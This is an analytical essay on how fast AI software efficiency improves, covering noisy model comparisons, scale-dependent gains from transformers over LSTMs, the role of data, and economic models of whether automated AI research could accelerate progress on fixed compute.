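Direct comparisons between two models can give very noisy estimates. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold reduction every month compounds to a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, per year. If the models had come out a year apart, the estimate would have been a factor of 5 per year, and if they had come out three years apart, 1.7.

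OpenAI and xAI trained their models differently, so a fast rate here mostly reflects how much compute xAI used, not a fivefold improvement in software in that month. The compute figures are also uncertain. Sevilla's margin of error for Gemini Ultra was a factor of five, and an error that large could account for the whole gap.

Most published trends cover longer periods, but each rests on a handful of models. When Ho and colleagues tracked the least compute used in each of ten narrow ranges of capability, the annual savings ran from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10-fold. They considered this method unreliable and put it in an appendix. Scher, who used essentially the same method, thought it better to rely on dozens of models than on twelve from Meta. His results ran from 2-fold a year at one score to 30,000-fold a year at another. The 30,000-fold trend began with xAI's Grok 3.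 About a week after Grok 3's release, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored in the same range and used far less compute by Epoch AI's estimate.

One critic argued that a few inefficient models were driving Scher's result. The critic said Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3 had used a great deal of compute to make up for poor algorithms, so later models would inevitably look efficient by comparison. The critic wanted separate estimates for catching up with these models and for catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini. When Scher reran the analysis without the two models, the weighted average fell from 57-fold a year to 44-fold, and the median stayed at 16-fold. The critic withdrew the claim about those models but still thought the method unreliable, because its results varied so widely and changed with choices that should not matter. Scher agreed that nobody should trust a particular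 number from it, which is why his overall range runs from 2 to 200.

Two other features of the method probably push its results up. It always selects the model with the lowest compute estimate, so it tends to pick underestimates. An early version of Scher's analysis gave about 200 times a year because Epoch AI's database had the wrong compute figures for a couple of models. The dataset also lacks weak models from before 2023. GPT-4 is the first model in it to pass scores of 5, 10, 15 and 20, although GPT-3.5 had already passed 5. Trends at the lowest scores therefore start from more compute than those scores required at the time.

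Scher's and the critic's forecasts were closer than their argument suggested. Each predicted the least training compute needed to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp one year after its release in September 2025. That model was trained on about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher expected a 20-fold reduction and the critic about 13-fold. The year is now over, so anyone with sound compute estimates for recent small models, and their scores on the same version of the index, can check both forecasts.

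### Compute that the estimates leave out

Estimates of the efficiency gained through distillation usually leave out the compute used to train the larger model. DistilBERT, an early model distilled from Google's language model BERT, kept 97% of BERT's performance with 3% of the training compute. That counts as a 33-fold gain in efficiency, but if BERT's own training is included, producing DistilBERT took 103% of the compute that BERT did. Distillation saves compute only for a developer that already has a larger model or can use someone else's.

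Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their main estimate for this reason. Including them lowered the estimate from 6 to 5 times a year, so known cases of distillation don't explain the high figures in their data. But developers often don't disclose whether they have distilled a model or trained it on synthetic text from a larger one. Ho and colleagues think OpenAI may have partly distilled o3, a leading model in its time, from GPT-4.5.

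Post-training adds a similar error. The benchmark scores include its benefits, but the compute figures mostly cover pre-training, because developers publish little about the rest. A model that used equal compute for pre-training and reinforcement learning would look twice as efficient as it was. Scher believes post-training took less than 10% as much compute as pre-training for the vast majority of the models he studied. If so, the error is small. The error will matter more in estimates that cover newer models.

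Inference compute is probably a larger omission, since Scher scored reasoning models at their highest effort. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, beat it with about a tenth of the training compute, which is consistent with a rapid fall in the compute needed. But the newer model also generated many more tokens per answer and cost more to run, so part of the apparent saving came from shifting compute from training to inference.

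Tuning models to benchmarks could also inflate the estimates, and even a small effect would matter. Ho and colleagues compared benchmarks for which leading developers report scores with benchmarks for which they don't. Capability was 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, but the difference was not statistically significant. With their value of k, however, 0.12 units is equivalent to doubling the training compute.

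### Catching up and moving ahead

Scher says explicitly that his figures describe catch-up progress, the fall in compute needed to match a capability that some model has already reached. Forecasting the best models requires estimates of frontier progress, which is how much more a developer can achieve with a given amount of compute than it could have with older methods. Researchers can observe catch-up progress once a smaller model matches a larger one, but to measure frontier progress they need to know how well a very large model would have performed with the old methods. Usually nobody trained that model, so they have to extrapolate from smaller ones.

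The two rates can differ greatly. Developers that are catching up can learn from the leader's outputs and often know something about its methods. They also know the capability is achievable, which the leader could not be sure of. If catch-up progress is 20-fold a year, a capability that took 10²⁶ FLOP would take followers 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP a year later. But the leader's next 10²⁶ FLOP may not be as productive as 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP would have been with the old methods.

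This is also why researchers disagree about distillation. Scher argues that an estimate of catch-up progress should include it, because followers will normally have existing models to learn from, unless the leading companies restrict access. Including it makes sense when estimating how soon many developers will have a dangerous capability, but not when estimating progress at the frontier, where there is no better model to distil. Figures of 20 to 60 are therefore a poor guide to how fast the best models will improve.

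A rate near 10 is more plausible for the frontier, but part of it may come from a single advance. Ho and Arden Berg also estimated in 2025 that reasoning methods reduced the compute needed roughly tenfold, based on early reasoning models' results on tests such as GPQA (graduate-level science) and MATH (competition problems). Epoch AI lists this among the few estimates for post-training, which most of the figures in the table capture poorly. A one-off gain of this size can explain the gap between rates of 3 and 10. If other software improved 3-fold a year for two years and reasoning added a single factor of ten, efficiency would rise 90-fold, or about 9.5 times a year. Over five years, the same factor of ten would raise the average to only 4.8 times a year. Forecasters who extrapolate 10 times a year are therefore assuming that developers will keep finding advances as large as reasoning every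 couple of years.

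## Does software progress depend on growing compute?

DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2. If software efficiency had improved tenfold a year over that period, DeepSeek-V3 would have needed only about a millionth of the compute that 2019 methods required for the same result. Epoch AI finds that hard to believe, because the two models' algorithms don't look different enough to explain so large a gain. One possible explanation for the recorded efficiency gains is that they depend on scale, so laboratories keep recording them just by enlarging their training runs. Another is better data, which could keep raising efficiency even if training compute stopped growing.

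### Why a steeper curve breaks the multiplication

Suppose a laboratory replaces an old training method with a new one, and the reducible part of the loss follows a scaling law under each:

old method: L − E = k₁ · C^(−γ₁)

new method: L − E = k₂ · C^(−γ₂)

The efficiency gain, G(C), is how many times more compute the old method needs to match a model that the new method trains with compute C. Setting the two losses equal gives:

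G(C) = (k₁ / k₂)^(1/γ₁) · C^(γ₂/γ₁ − 1)

If the two exponents are equal, C drops out and the new method saves the same factor at every scale. The two curves are parallel on a graph. If γ₂ is larger than γ₁, the new curve is steeper and the gain grows with compute, so the new method is a scale-dependent improvement.

Effective compute is training compute, C, multiplied by the efficiency gain from software, G. When G depends on C, a forecaster can no longer estimate the growth of each separately and multiply the two rates. Suppose G grows as C^0.42 and a laboratory increases its training compute fivefold a year. G then roughly doubles every year, even if nobody invents anything further, and effective compute grows about tenfold. A forecaster who treated C and G as independent would attribute this growth to five times more compute and software that is twice as efficient. If compute stopped growing,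 that forecaster would expect software efficiency to keep doubling, but those gains would stop immediately.

### From LSTMs to transformers

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the changes behind Ho and Besiroglu's estimate of software progress, which implies that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023.

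The first experiments were ablations, which remove one component at a time to measure its contribution. They started from a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, put back older components, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Moving the step that normalises values earlier in each layer gave a 1.87-fold gain in compute efficiency, while simplifying that step gave a 1.09-fold gain. A newer way of encoding word order gave 1.44-fold, and a newer activation function (the non-linear step in each layer) gave 1.17-fold. Different learning-rate schedules changed efficiency by less than 5%.

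Multiplying the separate gains from these changes gives 3.4, but undoing them all at once made the model worse by a factor of only 1.3. The researchers suggest that an old component works worse in a modern model than it did alongside the components of its own time. If so, studies that test innovations one by one and multiply the results will overstate progress. The researchers could account for a factor of less than 100 when they included gains that others had reported, such as about twofold for mixture-of-experts models (which use only some of their parameters for each token).

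Gundlach and colleagues then tested whether the gains grew with scale by training transformers and long short-term memory networks (LSTMs) at a range of sizes on the same web text. LSTMs were the standard language models before transformers. An LSTM reads text in order and carries forward a memory of fixed size, whereas a transformer can look back at every earlier token in its context. The transformer was 6.3 times more efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times more efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

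Between those points, compute rose 30-fold and the gain rose 4.1-fold, so the gain grew roughly as compute to the power 0.42. Extending that line gives the last two rows of this table:

| Transformer's training compute (FLOP) | Efficiency gain over an LSTM | Compute an LSTM would need (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 6.3 | 6 × 10¹⁵ |
| 3 × 10¹⁶ | 26 | 8 × 10¹⁷ |
| 10²⁰ | about 760 | 8 × 10²² |
| 10²³ | about 14,000 | 1.4 × 10²⁷ |

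The paper's own total is a 21,400-fold gain for a training run of 2 × 10²³ FLOP, including the twofold gain from mixture-of-experts. Measured in orders of magnitude, 91% of the total comes from two changes whose gains depend on scale: the move from LSTMs to transformers, and the rebalancing of model size and data that Hoffmann and colleagues recommended in 2022.

Gundlach and colleagues calculated the effect of the rebalancing from published scaling laws instead of measuring it. By their formula, correcting the older advice of Kaplan and colleagues makes training 1.2 times as compute-efficient at 10²⁰ FLOP and about 7 times as efficient at 10²³ FLOP. This one correction can therefore look like several years of progress if laboratories enlarge their training runs over the same period.

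For 2012 to 2023, the changes in the paper amount to a 6,930-fold gain, or about 2.2-fold a year. Better data, tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens) and many small innovations might explain the remaining factor of about three.

When gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Suppose developers train mixture-of-experts transformers with more compute each year but don't change their methods. Their efficiency appears to improve by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at twice that of ordinary transformers. A forecaster who extrapolates the 63% is predicting a growing advantage over LSTMs, which frontier developers no longer train.

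### How far the extrapolation holds

The experiments stop at 10¹⁸ FLOP, five orders of magnitude below the scale at which the paper reports its largest gains. Epoch AI adds that the LSTM runs stayed below 10¹⁷. An LSTM would need about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to match the transformer in the table's second row, so even the 26-fold gain appears to be extrapolated from a fitted line. Testing the last row directly would require training an LSTM with nearly three times the compute that Epoch AI estimates was used to train Grok 4.

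Small differences in slope greatly change the estimate when it is extrapolated this far. Gundlach and colleagues fitted exponents of 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the gain should grow with compute as C^0.39. Starting from the same 26-fold gain, it would reach about 9,000-fold at 10²³ FLOP, compared with 14,000-fold when extrapolated from the two points alone. In a revision of the paper, the total gain up to 2023 is 3,360-fold. That total falls to 485-fold if the gap between the exponents is a quarter smaller than fitted, and rises to about 36,000-fold if the gap is a quarter larger.

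The LSTMs may also have had worse settings. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. Better settings could narrow the gap. On the other hand, all the models trained on passages of only 128 tokens, so the experiments could miss any advantage that transformers have on long documents.

Gundlach and colleagues also compared their modern transformer with a 2017-style one. The exponents were 0.093 and 0.089, so the curves were almost parallel, and by the formula above the modern version's advantage would only about double between 10¹⁶ and 10²³ FLOP. Their results partly settle the disagreement between Ord and Ho over whether better algorithms change the constant or the exponent. The post-2017 improvements they tested mostly changed the constant, as Ord assumes, but the move from LSTMs to transformers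 changed the exponent, as Ho's argument requires.

The leading models of 2023 and 2025 were all transformers, so the move away from LSTMs can't explain efficiency gains between them, which limits what the study implies for current models. Other scale-dependent changes might explain those gains. The paper mentions newer ways of choosing the number of experts in a mixture-of-experts model, and Ho points out that the reinforcement learning recipes Khatri and colleagues compared also differ in slope.

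### Algorithms that need more compute than anyone has

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe an extreme form of scale-dependence. Let c be capability, A the quality of the algorithms and T training compute. The usual model is:

c = A · T

The alternative is:

c = min(A, T) · T

In the alternative model, a better algorithm helps only until A reaches T. Suppose T is 100 in arbitrary units and researchers improve A from 10 to 1,000. In the usual model, capability rises 100-fold, from 1,000 to 100,000. In the alternative, it rises only to 10,000. If the laboratory later increases T to 1,000, capability rises to 1,000,000, because the extra compute lets it benefit from the full improvement in A. Someone who assumed the usual model would calculate A by dividing capability by T, and would conclude that algorithms had improved tenfold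 during the compute expansion, although researchers had made that improvement earlier.

Cunningham and colleagues consider the LSTM experiments conclusive evidence against the usual equation, though they don't claim that AI development follows the extreme one. "Conclusive" seems too strong given the scale of those experiments. In their main calibration, they set the problem aside and assume that better algorithms and more compute raise the ECI equally.

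They also suggest why software progress might continue on fixed compute. Developers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they expected to keep scaling up. They had little reason to look for algorithms that needed more compute than they would have, and couldn't have tested them. If compute stopped growing, researchers could look for methods that made better use of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Economists call this directed technical change. If so, the historical link between software progress and scale reflects what developers chose to work on, and it would weaken once they had a reason to work on something else. Nobody has tested this at a leading laboratory, since none has had to stop scaling for long.

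### The case for data

Beren Millidge argued in a 2025 essay that most algorithmic progress is really data progress. Early language models learned from largely uncurated web pages. Developers now filter their text heavily, choose the mix of sources, and add synthetic text aimed at the tasks they want models to do well. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data and reinforcement learning environments, and Epoch AI reports that Surge AI, a training data supplier, had revenue of more than $1 billion by August 2025. Epoch AI considers synthetic data and distillation the strongest part of Millidge's argument.

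Filtering alone probably doesn't save enough compute to explain the fastest estimates. Gundlach and colleagues cite a large comparison of pre-training datasets whose creators claimed a tenfold gain for their best one, but most of the common web datasets in it were within a factor of three of one another. A gain of that size would explain the factor missing from the paper's total but falls far short of a million. Synthetic text and better practice tasks would have to supply most of the rest, and no public experiment has measured their effect on the best models.

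The effects of data and methods are also hard to separate in finished models. Two families of models from 2023 matched the score of DeepMind's 2021 model Gopher on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, with roughly a tenth of the compute. A commenter on a blog post about software progress offered this as evidence of better algorithms. Steven Byrnes, who wrote the post, replied that Gopher had trained on about 20 times more text from books, which could explain the result equally well. Sometimes the distinction between data and methods is unclear. For example, a set of programming exercises is useless for reinforcement learning without a training method that can learn from it.

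### Byrnes's decomposition

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who says he has never trained a language model, divides progress into five kinds:

| Kind of progress | Examples | Byrnes's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Core learning methods | Architectures, optimisers | The transformer and the 2022 rebalancing, then perhaps tenfold since 2018 |
| Longer contexts | Ways to store earlier text in less memory | Probably very important, but not quantified |
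| Optimisation for particular hardware | Faster code, lower numerical precision | Perhaps 20-fold over a crude first version, with a ceiling |
| Data | Expert-written text, synthetic text, filtering | Important, but not quantified for the best models |
| Changes that efficiency doesn't capture | Reasoning, images, tools | None |

A tenfold gain since 2018 is about 30% to 40% a year, much slower than most published estimates of software progress. Byrnes relies heavily on Gundlach and colleagues for the tenfold figure. One commenter objected that they tested only a handful of changes, while recent Chinese models use dozens of others, including an optimiser that alone gives about a twofold gain. One of the paper's researchers replied that the paper covers only the period up to mid-2023 and that many of those innovations came later. Byrnes then raised his estimate from between threefold and fivefold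 to tenfold, so the figure is a rough judgement.

Byrnes checked the decomposition against nanochat, Karpathy's latest reproduction of GPT-2. Karpathy estimates that OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2 in 2019. Nanochat matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73. Byrnes suggests that the 600-fold saving might be sixfold from cheaper hardware, fivefold from learning methods, 2.5-fold from optimisation and eightfold from data. The factors other than hardware multiply to 100 over seven years, or about 1.9-fold a year. Byrnes chose these factors to show that his account could fit the total, so they aren't independent evidence for it.

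He also warns about double counting. Suppose a company's cluster runs at 60% of its peak speed. The company adds more chips, and the larger cluster runs at only 40% until engineers rewrite the software and restore the 60%. The company might record a 1.5-fold gain in algorithms, while an outside analyst who assumes that both clusters run at 60% has already counted that gain as compute. Multiplying the two figures counts it twice. Byrnes suspects that double counting inflates Amodei's guess that efficiency improves fourfold a year, which would compound to about 16,000-fold over seven years. But Amodei was estimating the current rate, and the rate may have been lower in earlier years.

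### What each explanation leaves out

Scale-dependence doesn't easily explain progress on small models. GPT-2 was already a transformer, so the move away from LSTMs can't explain why matching it has become so much cheaper, and the rebalancing makes little difference at that scale. The move also can't explain the gain from GPT-3 to gpt-oss-20b, since both are transformers and OpenAI trained them with about the same compute. The rebalancing may explain part of that gain, but probably not all.

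It also doesn't explain the gains that Ho attributes to better data, which came in the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute. Reasoning methods probably contributed to those gains, and reinforcement learning compute missing from the published figures may have too, so the gains don't show that better data alone was enough.

Better training data doesn't easily explain the gains measured by loss. Ho and Besiroglu estimated their threefold annual gain from how well models predicted standard texts, and Byrnes argues that better training data improves such predictions only slightly. Data also can't explain the difference in slope between the LSTM and the transformer, because both were trained on the same text.

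Much of the apparent conflict may therefore come from using different measures. Estimates up to 2023 rely largely on loss, where scale-dependence fits well, while later ones rely on benchmarks, where better data can make a large difference. However, another commenter on Byrnes's post doubted that Ho and Besiroglu had mistaken scale for progress. Their data include many transformers of different sizes and dates, so if later models had been no better than earlier ones trained with the same compute, the fit should have shown no progress. The commenter conceded that the results are very noisy because compute and date rise together so closely in the data.

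Software progress that comes from better data may also depend on compute. Developers need large models and inference compute to generate synthetic text, and distillation requires a larger teacher model. Ho also notes that better data could make the scaling curve steeper. A halt in compute growth would affect progress less if that progress relied on people writing better exercises, or on filtering that takes little compute, than if it relied on ever larger teacher models.

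Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) treats scale-dependence as moderate evidence that efforts to limit algorithmic progress would fail without limits on compute, because developers who can keep enlarging their training runs can get more out of algorithms they already have. Forethought thinks scale-dependence could support arguments for or against a software intelligence explosion, depending on the model's other assumptions.

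Forecasts depend on the share of software progress that would disappear if training compute stopped growing. In the earlier example, a milestone needs a thousand times today's effective compute, and software improving threefold a year would reach it alone in 6.3 years. If half of that improvement, in orders of magnitude, came from growing compute, software would improve only 1.7-fold a year once compute stopped growing, and the milestone would take 12.6 years. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 89% of the gains they could account for between 2012 and 2023 to scale-dependent changes, but nobody has published a comparable figure for the methods developers have introduced since.

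## Can research effort replace compute?

Scale-dependence concerns the training runs that use a developer's methods, but finding those methods also takes compute, because researchers test most ideas by training models. Once AI can do research, a laboratory could multiply its research labour many times within a year, but it couldn't multiply its chips nearly as fast. How much faster software would then improve depends on whether more or better researchers can make up for the limited number of experiments they can run.

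### A formula with two inputs

Economists describe problems of this kind with a production function, a formula that relates inputs to output. Here the inputs are research labour, L, and experiment compute, K, and the output is effective research effort, F:

F = [γ · K^ρ + (1 − γ) · L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

The weight γ reflects how much compute matters relative to labour. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and a laboratory can raise F without limit by adding labour alone. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and a fixed stock of compute caps F. If σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes the Cobb–Douglas form, K^γ · L^(1 − γ), in which extra labour always raises F, but by smaller and smaller amounts.

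Suppose AI gives a laboratory a hundred times more research labour while its experiment compute stays fixed, and the two inputs have equal weight:

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Research effort with 100 times the labour | Research effort with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 (close substitutes) | 35 times | No ceiling |
| 1 (Cobb–Douglas) | 10 times | No ceiling |
| 0.83 | 6 times | 32 times |
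| 0.71 | 3.9 times | 5.7 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0 (perfect complements) | No change | No change |

The ceiling also depends on the weights. If compute had a weight of two-thirds instead of a half, the ceiling at σ = 0.83 would fall from 32 to about 8.

According to Forethought, economists' estimates for other parts of the economy imply a σ between about 0.45 and 0.87, which would cap the gain from unlimited labour at between 2-fold and 100-fold. Forethought doubts that these values apply to AI research. The underlying studies often cover settings in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, and nobody has tested the formula on a change of several orders of magnitude. Estimates over longer periods also tend to give a higher σ, perhaps because firms eventually reorganise production around the more abundant input.

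### Opposite answers from the same laboratories

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ for AI research itself. They assumed that laboratories choose the cheapest mix of researchers and compute. When compute gets cheaper relative to wages, a laboratory buys more of it per researcher, and the size of that response reveals σ:

ln(K / L) = σ · ln(w / p) + constant

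Here w is the wage and p is the price of compute. The dataset had 27 observations, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Whitfill and Wu took wages from financial statements where they could and otherwise from job advertisements and salary websites. For the price of compute, they used rental rates for the chips each laboratory was probably using.

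This gave σ = 2.58, which makes labour and compute close substitutes. But researchers may need experiments close in size to the largest training runs, and those experiments take more compute as the runs grow. Whitfill and Wu therefore replaced K with the number of near-frontier experiments a laboratory could run, which is its experiment compute divided by its training compute. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and zero means that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

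The same purchases can imply a σ above or below 1, depending on whether compute is counted in FLOP or in near-frontier experiments. Suppose wages stay the same, the price of a FLOP falls tenfold, and laboratories respond by using 100 times more experiment compute per researcher. Counted in FLOP, this implies σ = 2. Now suppose the largest training runs grow 1,000-fold over the same years. A near-frontier experiment then costs 100 times as much as before, and laboratories run a tenth as many per researcher, which implies σ = 0.5.

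Each version has a serious weakness. If raw compute were the right input, adding training compute to the regression should not have changed the estimate, but it did. The version with near-frontier experiments relies on worse data. Whitfill and Wu had one press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every laboratory in every year. The number of near-frontier experiments therefore never changes in their data. Epoch AI later estimated that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments, a ratio of nine to one. The error in the ratio would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside the laboratories knows whether it did.

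The estimate of 2.58 is also sensitive to how compute prices are calculated. It fell to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu used a different method. They describe the two results as qualitatively similar, but only a value below 1 implies a ceiling on what more research effort can achieve without more compute (about 300-fold, with equal weights). Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive.

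### When progress can sustain itself

Even if labour can replace compute, progress may slow because good ideas get harder to find. Researchers summarise this effect with r, the returns to software research. Davidson defines it through a question: when cumulative research effort doubles, how many times does software efficiency double? If A is software efficiency and Q is all the research effort so far, then:

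A = constant · Q^r

In the simplest model, AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, and compute for experiments is never scarce. Software that is twice as efficient lets the laboratory run twice as many AI researchers, so effort per year is proportional to A. Each time Q doubles, A rises by a factor of 2^r, and research then proceeds 2^r times faster. The next doubling of Q takes twice as much effort as the last one, so the time it needs changes by a factor of:

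2 / 2^r = 2^(1 − r)

With r = 1, every doubling takes equally long and progress is exponential. With r = 0.7, each doubling takes 23% longer than the one before, and progress slows. With r = 1.5, each takes 29% less time. If the first doubling took six months, infinitely many would fit within 21 months. That can't happen, so something outside the model, such as a physical limit, would have to end the acceleration. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) suggests that the time needed to produce each new generation of AI may have a minimum. Progress would then settle into fast exponential growth and eventually level off as software approached its limits.

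To estimate r from past data, researchers divide the logarithmic growth of software efficiency by that of research effort. Suppose cumulative effort doubles every year. If software efficiency triples each year, r is about 1.6, and if it rises tenfold, r is about 3.3. But suppose half of the software gain, on a logarithmic scale, came from growth in compute and would stop without it. Both values then halve, to 0.8 and 1.7, and the lower one is too low to sustain acceleration. Uncertainty about software progress therefore makes r uncertain too.

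*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) measures research effort in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models by the number of published papers. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports the central estimates of r as 1.2 to 1.9. It calculates that AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half if r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else held research back.

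Counting papers on language misses some of the relevant research effort. Language models use residual connections, for example, which came largely from computer vision. Ho and Whitfill therefore made a second estimate from OpenAI's inputs after late 2022. Compute spending grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold. They gave compute a weight of two-thirds, its approximate share of research spending, and assumed threefold software progress a year. These figures give an r of about 0.96, almost exactly at the threshold. Academic research probably grew more slowly than OpenAI did, so including it would raise the estimate.

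Both estimates assume that AI researchers could replace the whole research effort, including the chips used for experiments. In the Cobb–Douglas form with a compute weight of two-thirds, only the remaining third responds to extra labour, so acceleration requires r/3 to exceed 1. None of Ho and Whitfill's estimates of r is that high. With OpenAI's inputs, r would be high enough only if software had improved more than 30-fold a year. If labour and compute are complements, even a very high r is not enough. Whitfill and Wu show that acceleration on fixed compute would then require ideas to become so much easier to find as software improves that a constant number of human researchers could cause an explosion by themselves, which they consider fairly implausible.

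### How strong is the feedback now?

Cunningham and colleagues avoid choosing a production function by asking how strongly AI capability feeds back into research today. In their main model, better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and the added effort improves algorithms further. With human labour and compute held constant, progress accelerates by itself if:

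r · (growth in research effort per ECI point) · (ECI points per unit of growth in software efficiency) > 1

They measured growth in natural logarithms, so one unit is a 2.7-fold increase. They set r at 1 because software efficiency and research inputs had each roughly tripled every year. For the last term, they used 6.5 points, the slope from a regression of ECI scores on training compute. One extra ECI point would then have to raise research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

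For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 ECI points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Anthropic released 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had found no clear productivity gain from AI coding tools. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's figure is very likely too high, and total research effort rises by less than staff productivity because experiments also need chips. They conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough" to sustain acceleration, though it seems to be strengthening.

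The conclusion holds if software efficiency rises tenfold a year instead of threefold, but the margin is narrow. The threshold is about 19% at the threefold rate and 13% at the tenfold rate, both above the 9% from Anthropic. These figures divide the 14 ECI points a year that the best models have gained between software and training compute, according to their shares of the growth in effective compute. Changing only the rate of software growth to tenfold would make r 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7%. But at 6.5 points per unit, software alone would then add 15 points a year, more than the 14 gained from software and training compute together.

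An average over 16 points could also hide a recent rise. Chan and colleagues believe that gains from the newest systems are probably approaching the threshold. They cite Anthropic's report that AI completed 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level supervision, up from 1% in March.

Feedback strong enough to start an acceleration might still not last. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that process's compute to zero, overall efficiency would only double. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect AI research to produce growth spurts, especially where results are easy to check. Tadepalli models a similar limit, in which research consists of many tasks that can't replace one another. In his model, making AI more efficient is like adding workers to the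 tasks it can already do, while making it more capable reduces the number of tasks that only people can do. The model leaves out the compute used for experiments, so it covers only AI labour replacing human labour.

### Dividing research among many workers

Adding AI researchers may help less than these models assume, even with plenty of chips. Doubling all of a factory's inputs can double its output, but a second research team adds nothing if it discovers the same algorithm as the first. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that extra researchers speed up progress only if a laboratory can divide the work into different useful tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results.

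Standard models can assume that doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the pace of research, but they still imply that enough researchers could produce any amount of progress in any amount of time. Trammell's counterexample is a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, build them, test them and repeat the process.

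Some AI research must also be done in sequence. If a line of work needs twenty rounds of experiments, each lasting a week and depending on the results of the last, a hundred times more researchers and chips won't finish it in under twenty weeks. Trammell also identifies coordination as a constraint. A million AI researchers must avoid duplicating one another's plans, learn from one another's results and spread themselves across promising directions. Copies of a model can share code and experiment logs without years of training, which may bring a large one-time improvement over human teams. But copies also share biases, and Trammell suggests that Einstein and Bohr together may have made faster progress on quantum mechanics than a hundred copies of Einstein would have.

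He uses "parallelization technology" to mean the tools for dividing and combining work, such as Anthropic's teams of cooperating agents. In his model, effective research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or this technology. If the technology improves at least as fast as the number of researchers grows, the usual result about r still holds. If it improves more slowly than the number of researchers grows but faster than software improves, progress still accelerates, but later. If it improves more slowly than software, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it keep rising.

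In Trammell's model, an r below 1 still rules out an explosion on fixed inputs, but an r above 1 no longer guarantees one. Trammell doesn't claim that the constraint will bind. Hardly anyone has measured how well AI research can run in parallel, and past data provide little evidence because laboratories have never had a sudden surplus of researchers.

### Choosing better experiments and running smaller ones

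Most of the estimates treat automation as an increase in the number of researchers, but AI may also have better research taste and learn more from each experiment, as the AI Futures Project expects. In the production function, better taste acts on K rather than L, so it helps even if labour and experiments are perfect complements and adding researchers alone would achieve nothing. Forethought cites a survey of eight AI researchers whose median guess was that progress would be six times faster if all of a company's researchers were as good as its best one rather than its typical one.

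*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures this skill directly, using a benchmark of eight open-ended AI research problems, such as selecting pre-training data. The model under test only designs experiments and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent, the same in every run, carries out the experiments. Each attempt has 40 hours on one H100 chip. At least two human experts tried each problem under the same conditions, and the best human attempt became the baseline. A model that matches the baseline in half the chip time has a compute multiplier of 2.

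The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Among leading models, the multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The quality of the final results, however, has doubled every 14.6 months throughout. Recent models reach an expert's level much sooner, but their lead in the quality of final results is growing more slowly.

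A multiplier of 2.3 means finishing in less than half the time on the same chip, so it would shorten the sequences of experiments that concern Trammell. It doesn't mean a laboratory could manage with less than half the chips. The benchmark also favours problems with quick feedback, and none of them needs more than one chip, so it can't show whether models choose well among compute-heavy experiments near the frontier.

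Other evidence suggests that poor experiment design can limit research more than compute does. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) gave OpenAI's Codex agent much faster chips for eight research projects, with a matched budget. The average score that an AI reviewer gave its papers fell from 4.51 to 4.26. These agents carried out whole projects, including writing the paper, so they had more ways to fail than the models in TasteVal. Better judgement would help such agents more than extra chips, but once their judgement improved, compute could become the limit again.

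Researchers can also save compute by running smaller experiments. Whitfill and Wu include this in their model by defining the number of useful experiments as:

E = x · (experiment compute / training compute)

If a laboratory can learn what it needs from runs a thousandth the size of its largest, x is 1,000. AI researchers who could manage with runs a tenth of that size would raise x to 10,000 and increase E tenfold on the same chips. More efficient algorithms don't change x, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and frontier runs by the same factor.

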